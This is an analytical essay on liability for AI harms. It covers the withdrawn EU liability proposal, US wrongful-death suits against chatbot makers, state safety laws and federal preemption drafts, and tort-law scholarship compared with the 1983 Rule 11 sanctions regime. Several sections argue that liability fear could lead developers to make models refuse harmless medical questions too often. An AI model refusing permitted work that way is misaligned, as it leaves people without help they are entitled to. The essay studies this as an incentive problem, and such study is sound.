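The Commission announced in its February 2025 work program that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among the EU's legislators. Some opponents thought the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered enough, and industry groups feared another layer of rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the text, opposed the withdrawal and argued that companies would face different national laws across the EU. The Commission completed the withdrawal later that year.

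As a result, a European consumer injured by a defective AI product will get considerable help proving their claim, while a small business that loses its stock can rely only on ordinary national law. This difference has little to do with how dangerous the system is or how carefully the developer behaved.

### Injury suits in American courts

The best-known American cases concern people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind a role-playing chatbot app, along with Google, over the 2024 death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage,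 to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Other courts can adopt Conway's reasoning, but an early ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind them.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the developer of ChatGPT in a California state court in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They claimed negligence, and strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The suit was still pending in the autumn of 2026.

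OpenAI faces 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and are product defects.

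The families could still sue for negligence if OpenAI wins this argument, and they would still need to prove a defect and causation if it loses. Causation may be the hardest part of these cases, since a suicide usually has many causes and the parties will dispute the other possible ones.

Suits by people injured by a chatbot's user instead raise the question of whether the developer owed them a duty. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepted this argument, it would end the case without considering how carefully OpenAI had designed ChatGPT.

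Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida brought one in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, especially parents, with unfounded claims that its products were safe. The complaints also cover the collection of children's data and the risk of AI agents committing computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Courts in nine states will consider many of the same allegations. The facts overlap with those in the families' cases, but a deception claim depends on what the company told the public and doesn't require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

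### State fines and federal preemption

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and only the state can enforce these duties. When the AI developer Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that companies would have to live up to their published commitments or face monetary penalties. A developer can owe a fine for filing an incident report late even if nobody was hurt. Victims of a disaster would have to sue under ordinary tort law, and the developer might owe no fine if it had filed every report on time.

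The fines are small for companies of this size. State laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Damages have no such limit, so a serious injury suit is probably a bigger financial threat to a large developer. The fines' one advantage as a deterrent is that the state can impose them before anything goes wrong.

Congress could override these laws through *preemption*, in which a valid federal law displaces state law. Most current federal proposals include some preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). It would require audits of large developers and set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP. At that rate, a month-long violation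 could cost $30 million, ten times the highest state cap. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall as written. The sponsors introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this draft too would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, while leaving child safety laws in place. The draft would still allow damages suits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability", in a statement that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and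 Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticizes. Judges develop common law case by case, and in the United States it includes most of negligence and product liability.

Hashim reports that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on the ground of catastrophic risk. A state court could still order a developer to pay for an injury, but only a federal court could suspend a model on that ground. The Commerce Department would have to request the suspension, and the judge would have to weigh the harm it would do to the model's developer and users. The threshold is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

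Critics focused on these parts and on the preemption of state safety laws. Mowshowitz argued that the government needs to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some AI disasters can't be undone. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on preemption, and noted that the threshold came from California law and would not absolve companies of liability.

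If Congress removed state safety laws but preserved the common law, injured people might still be somewhat worse off. In many states, a plaintiff can use the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive proof. Plaintiffs would lose that support unless the federal standards could serve the same purpose. The AI LEAD Act is more favorable to plaintiffs. It treats a product that breaks an applicable safety law as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, and it lets states keep stronger protections. Compliance with the law would count in a developer's favor but would not settle the case.

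### Scholarly proposals

Legal scholars have mostly argued about disasters too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for the developers of the most advanced systems, arguing that training and releasing them is abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Weil thinks negligence is too narrow. A court can judge whether a developer skipped a known precaution, but it will rarely find that the developer was careless to build the system at all, or that it should have spent more on safety research whose results nobody could predict. Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to weigh both decisions itself.

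Strict liability fails when the harm exceeds what the developer and its insurers can pay, or when nobody is left to sue. Weil's solution is to charge for the largest risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed the same danger. In simplified form, the extra award is

D = (q × U) / p

where U is the size of the harm nobody could pay for, q the probability that the system would have caused it, and p the probability of the smaller accident that did reach court. Say that a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $10 million. If it also had a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident caused by the same flaw, the award in that case would be $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion. Before release, the developer would then face an expected payment equal to the uninsurable risk it was creating.

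The award is hard to set because it depends on q, and experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of ten. If q were one in a million, the award would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. The method also requires a smaller accident to occur first, so a flaw that caused no harm before a catastrophe would never lead to an award. Under current American law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. If the smaller accident did $2 million of damage, a $1 billion award would be 500 times that. Weil also favors compulsory liability insurance, which is easier to enact and would give insurers a reason to examine developers' safety practices.

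In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi favors focusing on the people who build AI systems. Choi worries that debates about whether the technology is safe distract from what developers did and what they should have done, which a negligence case examines. Negligence also spares a careful developer whose product fails anyway, which is fairer to developers but can leave victims uncompensated. Much therefore depends on who defines reasonable care. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi considers judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts do with doctors, but thinks strict liability is more suitable in the near term, while AI is still new to society. The two articles are easier to reconcile if the law should move to negligence once the field has settled practices.

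*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers already face substantial liability under existing law, particularly if they release models without rigorous testing or the safeguards that leading companies use. It also finds a lot of uncertainty, since the law varies by state and courts have decided few relevant cases. On this view, the disagreement between strict liability and negligence is less urgent than it looks, because a developer with poor safety practices could lose under either and legislators could do some good just by making the rules clearer.

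Others doubt that lawsuits are the right tool. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard analysis, argues that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than the government does, since it lets them choose the precautions, and when harm is rare enough that regulating everyone would waste money. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape suit. Advanced AI fits both descriptions. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt any developer, and victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. This suggests using liability for ordinary injuries and regulation for catastrophes, though regulators would first need much better access to what developers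 know.

A different group of critics wants to limit liability because they fear that juries will punish useful products for rare failures. Dean Ball, for instance, proposed in 2025 that developers who meet standards set by private certifying bodies should receive protection from tort suits. Ball and Weil both start from the concern that juries have little basis for judging a new technology. Weil would no longer have juries decide whether a developer took enough care, while Ball would have specialists decide this before the product is released.

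## How far a sanctions rule can inform liability for AI

Weil and Ball disagree partly about how AI developers would respond to liability. Developers might respond as lawyers did to the 1983 rule, but that depends on how similar the two situations are.

No published work appears to have compared mandatory litigation sanctions with AI liability. Scholarship on Rule 11 and AI is mostly about lawyers who file briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* is about whether the rule can deal with such lawyers. Rodriguez (2026) reviewed the sanctions decisions and found that judges were inconsistent and that the penalties had failed to deter. Those judges applied the 1993 rule, which lets them leave a violation unpunished, and they sanctioned users of AI rather than developers. But the finding still shows that a sanctions rule can deter too little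 as well as too much.

The closest comparison with tort law comes from *Business Guides*, an older case unrelated to AI. The company, which had sued over errors in its own list, argued that punishing it for an honest mistake created a new tort. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed in dissent, calling the tort "negligent prosecution". Most states hold people liable for bringing a groundless suit only if they acted with malice or an improper purpose. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court replied that the rule's main aim was to deter baseless filings, not to reward their victims, and that the trial judge had refused to compensate the defendant for the wider damage to its business. Under the majority's reading, however, an honest but careless company still owed money, which is close to how negligence law would treat a developer.

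| | 1983 rule | Liability for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated act | Signing and filing a court paper | Designing, releasing or using an AI system |
| Standard | Reasonable inquiry | Reasonable care or a product free of defects; under strict liability, care is irrelevant |
| Injury | Not necessary | Necessary in a damages suit |
| Usual enforcer | Opponent in the same lawsuit | Injured person, in a new lawsuit |
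| Who decides | Judge | Judge or jury |
| Who pays | Lawyer, client or both | Developer, deployer or both, often through an insurer |
| Who receives the money | Usually the opponent | Injured person, who often owes their lawyer a share |
| What is lost if the act is given up | A claim or defense that might have succeeded | A useful product or feature |

### Vague standards and private enforcers

The reasonableness standard in both regimes is fairly predictable for routine conduct, because earlier cases show what courts expect, but much less so for a new legal argument or a new kind of AI agent. The Federal Judicial Center found 69 published appeals decisions from 1984 to 1989 that reversed a sanction. In about 13 of them, the appeals court held that the sanctioned claim or defense was right. That is a small number for six years, but those lawyers had to appeal to escape a penalty for a correct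 legal position.

Both regimes also rely on people who gain from enforcing them. In the Center's five districts, parties made 1,197 of the 1,264 requests for sanctions, and judges raised the other 67. Depending on the district, between 70% and 93% of the sanction orders awarded money to the opponent, while only 18 of the 205 orders included a fine paid to the court. *The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011* (Hoffman, 2011) argues that lawyers filed so many motions partly because they came to see the rule as a way to recover their costs. Hoffman was opposing a bill to bring back mandatory sanctions, but the Center's figures support the point about payment. Lawyers for injured people have a similar interest in AI suits. The commentary *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes trial lawyers as businesspeople who would like a larger market.

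Enforcing the 1983 rule, however, was much cheaper than suing over an injury caused by AI. The opponent was already in court with a lawyer and could add a paragraph about sanctions to a motion to dismiss, while someone injured by an AI system has to find a lawyer and start a lawsuit. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI legal services, points out that people turn to these services because they lack the expertise and money that a lawsuit requires. The sanctions record therefore probably exaggerates how many weak claims an AI liability law would attract, at least for small injuries. The difference in cost would shrink if losing developers had to pay the claimant's legal fees, as they would under the AI LEAD Act.

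### Penalties for people seeking a remedy

The 1983 rule penalized people for asking a court for help, whereas tort law makes people pay for harm they cause. Between 52% and 72% of the sanctions requests in the five districts targeted the plaintiff's side. Kennedy warned against readings of the rule that "make honest claimants fear to petition the courts". Anyone who dislikes the rule because it deterred claimants has some reason to welcome AI liability, which helps injured people sue. And when fear of a sanction stops a sound lawsuit, a wrongdoer escapes and a victim goes without compensation, which is usually more serious than fear of liability leading a company to drop a chatbot feature. On this point, the sanctions record makes AI liability look worse than it should.

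The best reply is that in both regimes, the person who risks the penalty gets only part of the benefit of acting. A lawyer who files a difficult but honest claim earns a fee, while the client receives most of any award. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes a similar argument about general-purpose AI models, which benefit many people besides their developers. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would rationally make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if its decision to answer was unjustified. But Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make even negligence deter too much. Studies of the 1983 rule are relevant because they show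 how people behaved when a careful decision might still cost them money.

Weil and Shavell address the problem of lost benefits differently, by keeping strict liability and subsidizing beneficial activities. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't affect the decision about medicine doses. The developer would receive the subsidy either way, and refusing to answer would still be safer. A subsidy that rewarded particular answers could work in principle but would be extremely difficult to administer.

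### Injury and the value of investigating

A careless filing could cost a lawyer money even if it hurt nobody, but a careless AI developer owes damages only if someone is hurt and can prove that the carelessness caused it. Many careless releases will cost the developer nothing, so the sanctions record probably overstates how often careless AI developers would be penalized. But when a case reaches trial, the jury will know that someone was badly hurt, so hindsight bias is a bigger danger than it was for a judge reading a weak complaint.

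The need to prove an injury also affects how much people want to know about their own risks. The 1983 rule required lawyers to investigate, so a lawyer who had checked a claim and kept notes had a better defense. As one would expect, most federal practitioners in Spokane reported more thorough investigation. A developer's tests are evidence of care, but they may also prove that the system can cause the harm and that the company knew, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks that fear of lawsuits therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that only regulation before release can properly fix this.

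Developers may also prefer to release models in ways that make harm hard to trace. A company can keep logs of what users do if it runs a model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence, unlike strict liability, gives the company some reason to avoid the riskier release, because a jury might consider that choice careless.

One of the more encouraging findings about the 1983 rule, that lawyers investigated more, may therefore not apply to AI developers. Lawyers who investigated could also discover problems with their claims, but they could usually drop a claim without losing much. Withdrawing a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it is a much harder decision. A liability law would be more likely to encourage testing if another law required the tests.

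### Judges and juries

The judges who decided on sanctions knew what preparing a lawsuit involves. For this reason, Kennedy accepted an objective standard for lawyers, but he thought judges had no comparable expertise in how a company should run its business. By that reasoning, courts will make more mistakes about AI developers than they made about lawyers. Lawyers could also learn what to expect from a particular judge. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 58% of judges said they had imposed sanctions at about the same frequency over the years. A developer facing an American jury has no such history to consult, so the sanctions record probably understates the uncertainty that developers face.

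Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about the courts. They decide whether a carmaker was negligent by looking at its policies, its decision to release the car and the accident rate, and they could do the same for AI without understanding how a model works internally. Judges can also reject whole categories of claims before a jury hears them. American courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses. The division between judge and jury matters less in Europe, where judges usually decide product liability cases alone. Ramakrishnan's argument is reassuring about products with a long history, but a new AI agent may have no accident rate.

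### Harms too large to pay for

A typical sanction was a few thousand dollars, which most law firms could pay. Damages for AI harms could be thousands of times larger. As long as the developer can pay, larger sums give it more reason to avoid risk, so overdeterrence could be worse than it was under the 1983 rule. Once the harm exceeds everything the developer owns, the problem reverses, because making the harm even larger adds nothing to what the developer will pay. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Under strict liability, and ignoring insurance, its expected payment is

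p × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of the harm, L its size and A the company's assets.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The last column of the table adds each program's cost to the expected payment under strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected payment | Developer's total cost |
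|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is easily worth its cost for society. It costs $150 million more than the advanced program and prevents $800 million more in expected harm. But the developer does best with the basic program, because the developer can never lose more than $5 billion.

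Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing even after a disaster. This is right if the court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer would then pay $50 million for that program and face no liability, which is cheaper than $60 million for the basic one. But Learned Hand's test would require the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million. A developer that expected the court to apply the test correctly would save money by choosing the basic program and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem in this example only if the court requires less care than Hand's test does.

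How many developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, but smaller developers might not. Trout used company finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annual revenue was about $2 billion, so the conclusion about smaller developers may be out of date for the most successful ones. The conclusion about the four large companies doesn't extend to a disaster costing $1 trillion. Insurance currently helps little, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

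Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and favors compulsory insurance for catastrophes, thinks other problems matter more than bankruptcy: developers are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits competitors, and many founders are overconfident. These problems would lead even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused to take too little care. Evidence that lawyers were too afraid of small penalties may therefore seem irrelevant to people mainly worried about catastrophes.

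The sanctions record is still useful because the same company can be too cautious about one risk and too careless about another. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that startups selling AI legal advice will ignore any liability beyond their assets, but also that the threat of lawsuits could discourage them from developing useful services. A larger developer might make its chatbot refuse harmless medical questions while spending too little to prevent a catastrophic cyberattack. The sanctions record is relevant to the refusals but provides almost no evidence about the cyberattack.

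### Deciding which findings carry over

Three questions help to decide whether a finding about the 1983 rule applies to a particular AI law:

1. Does the AI law contain whatever caused the effect in the courts?
2. Could the developer pay for the harm?
3. Would the remaining differences make the effect stronger or weaker?

The finding that judges disagreed about what counts as a reasonable inquiry carries over to a negligence suit over a chatbot's medical advice, because the disagreement came from a vague standard of care, which such a suit would share. The developer could probably pay damages, and the novelty of the technology would tend to make disagreement worse. The exact rates at which judges imposed sanctions do not carry over. The finding is much less relevant to a strict liability claim, where care is not at issue. The finding that lawyers investigated more carries over only if testing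 reduces a developer's expected liability, which depends on how courts treat the test results.

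## Lawful conduct given up for fear of a penalty

A penalty for carelessness also affects careful people, because they can't be sure a court will agree they were careful. They may take more precautions than the law requires or give up the activity altogether. Economists call it *overdeterrence* when a penalty discourages lawful and useful conduct. This was one of the most serious criticisms of the 1983 rule, and it is a common argument against making AI developers pay for harm.

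### A case that nobody files

Suppose a client has an arguable claim for $30,000. The lawyer will receive a third of any award, and nothing if the client loses. The lawyer puts the chance of winning at 30% and expects to spend $2,500 in time and expenses. The expected fee is 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000, which leaves an expected gain of $500.

Now add a 10% risk that a judge will find the lawyer's inquiry inadequate and impose a $6,000 sanction. The lawyer's expected gain becomes

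pF − c − qS

where p is the chance of winning, F the fee, c the cost of the work, q the chance of a sanction and S its size. Here that is $3,000 − $2,500 − $600 = −$100, and the lawyer turns the client away. Any risk of a sanction above 8.3% would have the same effect.

The client loses far more than the lawyer saves. The client loses a 30% chance of keeping $20,000, which is worth $6,000, because the case has become a $100 loss for the lawyer. Society's loss is harder to measure, since the defendant saves what the client would have won and the claim may have been unsound.

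The lawyer could also investigate further. If another $300 of work cut the risk of a sanction from 10% to 2%, the expected gain would be $500 − $300 − $120 = $80, and the lawyer would file a better-prepared case. If the extra work cost $500, the lawyer would drop the case. Whether the penalty leads to a better-prepared case or to no case can thus depend on how much protection the lawyer gets for the cost of investigating further.

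Bone (1997), in *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, points out that most economic models had assumed that plaintiffs know their suits are frivolous, although many of the suits people call frivolous come from plaintiffs who never investigated. A penalty can make such plaintiffs investigate before filing, and some will discover that they have a good claim.

A penalty also works better alongside a larger reward for winning. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, consider a penalty T on every plaintiff who loses. Treating lawyer and client as one party, the expected gain from suing is

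pA − (1 − p)T − c

where A is the award. Take an award of $10,000, costs of $2,500, and two plaintiffs with chances of 60% and 30%. Without a penalty they expect to gain $3,500 and $500, so both sue. A $2,000 penalty for losing reduces these figures to $2,700 and −$900. Raising the award to $11,333 restores the stronger plaintiff's $3,500 but leaves the weaker one at −$500. Only the weaker plaintiff gives up.

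The 1983 rule imposed a penalty without offering a larger award for winning, so it made even strong cases less attractive to bring, though much less so than weak ones. But the penalty applied only if a court found inadequate inquiry, so a plaintiff could lose without incurring it. The AI LEAD Act's one-way recovery of legal fees would instead make both strong and weak suits more attractive.

### Uncertain standards of care

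The standard model of how people respond to a vague legal standard comes from Calfee and Craswell's 1985 Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. A version appeared in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

Let x be the amount of risk that someone takes, B(x) their benefit from taking it, and L(x) the expected harm to other people. The best level for society, x*, is where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit:

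B′(x*) = L′(x*)

If the law sets the limit on risk at x* and everyone knows it, people take exactly that much risk. Taking less would give up some benefit and save them nothing, while taking more would make them pay for the harm.

Now suppose that nobody knows where the court will draw the line. Let F(x) be the probability that the court finds x too risky. The person's expected gain is

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

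and at the best level, x*, the slope of this gain is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The first term is positive and reflects the chance of escaping liability, which tempts people to take too much risk. The second is negative. A little extra care reduces the chance of having to pay for the *whole* harm, including the part that even a careful person would have risked, which pushes people to take too little risk. Uncertainty can therefore lead to too much or too little care, depending on which term is larger.

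Suppose a small developer sells hospitals a tool that translates discharge instructions for patients who don't speak English. A mistranslated dose could cause an injury costing $10 million. The developer buys insurance at a premium equal to its expected liability, so bankruptcy is not an issue. It chooses among three levels of testing:

| Testing | Cost | Chance of injury | Chance that a court then finds negligence | Cost of testing plus expected harm | Developer's cost under negligence |
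|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $20,000 | 5% | 90% | $520,000 | $470,000 |
| Reasonable | $100,000 | 2% | 30% | $300,000 | $160,000 |
| Extensive | $140,000 | 1.8% | 5% | $320,000 | $149,000 |

Reasonable testing is best for society. A court that judged perfectly would never hold a developer who had tested reasonably liable, but this court does so 30% of the time, perhaps because of hindsight. The developer therefore chooses extensive testing, which costs another $40,000 and prevents only $20,000 of expected harm, but saves the developer $51,000 in expected liability.

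The result changes if few victims sue. If only one injured patient in ten realized that the tool was at fault, expected liability would fall by nine tenths. The developer would then choose light testing, which would cost $65,000 in total, compared with $106,000 for reasonable testing. A vague standard alone is therefore not enough to conclude that companies will be too careful.

Calfee and Craswell also show that people may take too much care or too little even when courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. In their example, too little care is most likely when the best precautions remove nearly all the risk, because people then have little remaining harm to fear paying for. This is another reason, besides limited assets, why a developer could be too cautious about everyday medical questions, where some errors are worth tolerating, but too careless about rare disasters.

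Uncertainty about the standard can push people toward excessive care because someone who falls just short of it owes for the whole harm, while someone who just meets it owes nothing. If negligent defendants paid only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, this pressure would disappear, and uncertainty could lead only to too little care. The 1983 rule created a similar jump in liability, because a lawyer whose inquiry fell slightly short could owe all the expenses that the filing had caused, but judges' freedom to choose a smaller sanction reduced the jump.

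Courts could, in theory, correct for excessive care by reducing damages. Halving them in the example would bring the developer's total cost to $130,000 for reasonable testing and $144,500 for extensive testing, so the developer would choose reasonable testing. But a court would need to know how often courts make mistakes and how developers react to set the right discount. If most victims never sued, the discount would make matters worse.

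*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) argues that some uncertainty about where the line falls between lawful and unlawful conduct can raise welfare. It deters unlawful conduct less and lawful conduct more, but the people who give up lawful actions are mostly those who had little to gain from them. This is less reassuring when most of the benefit goes to others, as with the lawyer in the example, who had only $500 to gain from a case worth $6,000 to the client.

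### Strict liability and benefits to other people

Under strict liability the court doesn't judge the developer's care, so mistakes about care can't distort the choice of testing. Because the developer pays for testing and for all the harm (the fifth column of the table), it chooses reasonable testing. However, it may decide not to sell the tool at all.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Driving is the usual example. As *Sharing Residual Liability* notes, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has roughly ten times the chance of an accident as someone who drives 1,000. If z is the amount of the activity, U(z) its benefit, x the spending on care per unit, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm, the goal is to maximize

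U(z) − z[x + p(x)h]

Under strict liability, the injurer bears all of these costs and chooses the right levels of care and activity. Under negligence with accurate courts, a careful injurer ignores the remaining harm, p(x)h, and engages in too much of the activity. Shavell assumes that nobody is averse to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run, and he counts the parties' benefits from their activities.

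Say that the translation tool would earn the developer $50,000 a year after paying for reasonable testing and every other cost except liability. With that level of testing, the expected results are:

| Liability rule | Expected liability | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, accurate courts | $0 | $50,000 |
| Negligence, 30% chance of a mistaken finding | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
| Strict liability | $200,000 | −$150,000 |

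Under negligence with mistakes, extensive testing would make the tool barely worthwhile. The gain would be $50,000 − $40,000 − $9,000 = $1,000, which the fees for a few hours of a defense lawyer's time would eliminate. Under strict liability, extensive testing would increase the loss to $170,000.

Whether withholding the tool is a mistake depends on who benefits from it. If the developer's $50,000 is the entire net benefit, the tool does $200,000 of harm to produce it and should stay off the market. Strict liability would keep it off, but accurate negligence would not. Now suppose the tool also spares patients complications worth $300,000 a year, and neither they nor the hospitals pay the developer for that benefit. The tool's benefits then exceed its harm by $150,000, but strict liability still keeps it off the market.

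A developer could offset the risk of liability by charging more if someone were willing to pay for the product's benefits. Overdeterrence is therefore most likely for products whose users pay little or that benefit third parties, such as free chatbots and downloadable models.

Calfee and Craswell find that people who dislike risk take even more care under an uncertain standard when the penalty covers the whole harm. This fits Hess's Spokane survey, in which the 1983 rule deterred solo practitioners from taking cases more than it deterred lawyers in large firms. Very few government lawyers reported being deterred.

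### What lawyers said they gave up

Kritzer and Zemans analyzed responses from 2,421 lawyers in the American Judicature Society's 1991 survey. Of these, 29.7% said they had changed their conduct in the previous year because of possible sanctions, even though nobody had raised Rule 11 against them. In answer to a separate question, 18.3% said they had declined or discouraged a case. By comparison, 7.7% had worked on a case in which the court imposed a sanction, and some of those lawyers were on the winning side.

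The 29.7% includes good effects as well as bad ones. Lawyers were asked whether they had "specifically done something, or consciously decided not to do something" because of the rule. The examples they were given included dropping or modifying claims and defenses, filing in state court instead of federal court, and "undertaking additional investigation or research". A lawyer who did more research would have answered yes, and so would one who abandoned a sound claim.

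The question about declined cases was narrower, but the 18.3% still combines four kinds of answer. Lawyers were asked whether, primarily because of Rule 11, they had done any of the following:

- advised a client "not to pursue a lawsuit that you thought had some merit"
- advised a client to settle "to avoid a suit that would be difficult to defend"
- declined "a paying client in a particular matter"
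- declined "a pro bono client", one whom the lawyer would have represented for free

Only the first answer specifies that the case had merit. Advising a client with a weak defense to settle may be exactly what the drafters wanted, and the clients in the last two groups may have had good claims or hopeless ones. The published figure combines all four answers. It also counts lawyers rather than cases, so a lawyer who turned away one client in a hundred counts as much as one who turned away ten. The survey therefore shows that fear of the rule was common, but not how many good cases people gave up because of it.

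In districts where more lawyers had been in a case with a sanction, more had also changed their conduct. The correlation across the eleven districts was about 0.6, but for declined cases it was only about 0.1. In northern Mississippi, 29.2% of lawyers had declined or discouraged a case, the highest share of any district, though their experience of sanctions was exactly average. Lawyers in the Los Angeles district had the second-highest experience of sanctions, but only 13.3% had declined or discouraged a case.

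Eleven districts are too few for firm conclusions. Lawyers may have turned clients away because of what they had heard about sanctions, whatever their local judges were doing. Turning away weak cases may also have kept sanctions low in some places, which would hide a real connection between sanctions and declined cases. Kritzer and Zemans controlled for type of practice, firm size and other factors, and still found unexplained differences between districts in declined cases. For most of their other measures, the differences disappeared.

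Hess asked more directly about merit, though of far fewer people. These are the shares of lawyers who reported each effect:

| Effect of the rule | Mainly federal practice (41 lawyers) | Mainly state practice (247 lawyers) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a case they considered meritorious | 15% | 10% |
| Left out a meritorious claim or defense | 23% | 14% |
| Became less willing to argue for extending or changing the law | 11% | 20% |

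The 15% amounts to about six people, and the questions covered several years instead of one. Most lawyers reported none of these effects. But Hess points out that the few abandoned arguments may have been the ones that would have changed the law. The state lawyers' answers are odd, since the local state court imposed only four sanctions in 1990. Twice as many of them had become reluctant to press for new law, which again suggests that fear did not closely follow the actual risk.

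The effect also varied by field. A quarter of Hess's federal practitioners said they had become less willing to bring civil rights claims. Tobias (1992), in *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11*, found that the rule had not dissuaded environmental plaintiffs from suing or pressing their cases vigorously. Courts had published only fourteen opinions applying the rule in such cases since 1983. Trial judges found violations by environmental plaintiffs in five, and appeals courts reversed two of those findings. Money may explain part of the difference, since some environmental plaintiffs were large organizations with millions of members, while many civil rights lawyers had few resources to risk.

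### What judges and case files showed

Federal trial judges saw little sign that lawyers were withholding arguments for fear of sanctions. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, only 5% of the 503 judges who answered said that the rule had impeded the development of the law. One of them suspected that lawyers had become unwilling to push for new doctrine, "but I am not in a position to prove this". Another judge, who saw no problem, said that lawyers could simply state that they were advancing a new theory.

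The case files support the majority. Willging read the civil rights files with sanctions and concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. The usual reason for a sanction was inadequate legal research. The lawyers had not addressed the precedents against them, and seemed either to be ignoring them or not to know about them. The sample is small, with 26 sanctions against represented civil rights plaintiffs or their lawyers.

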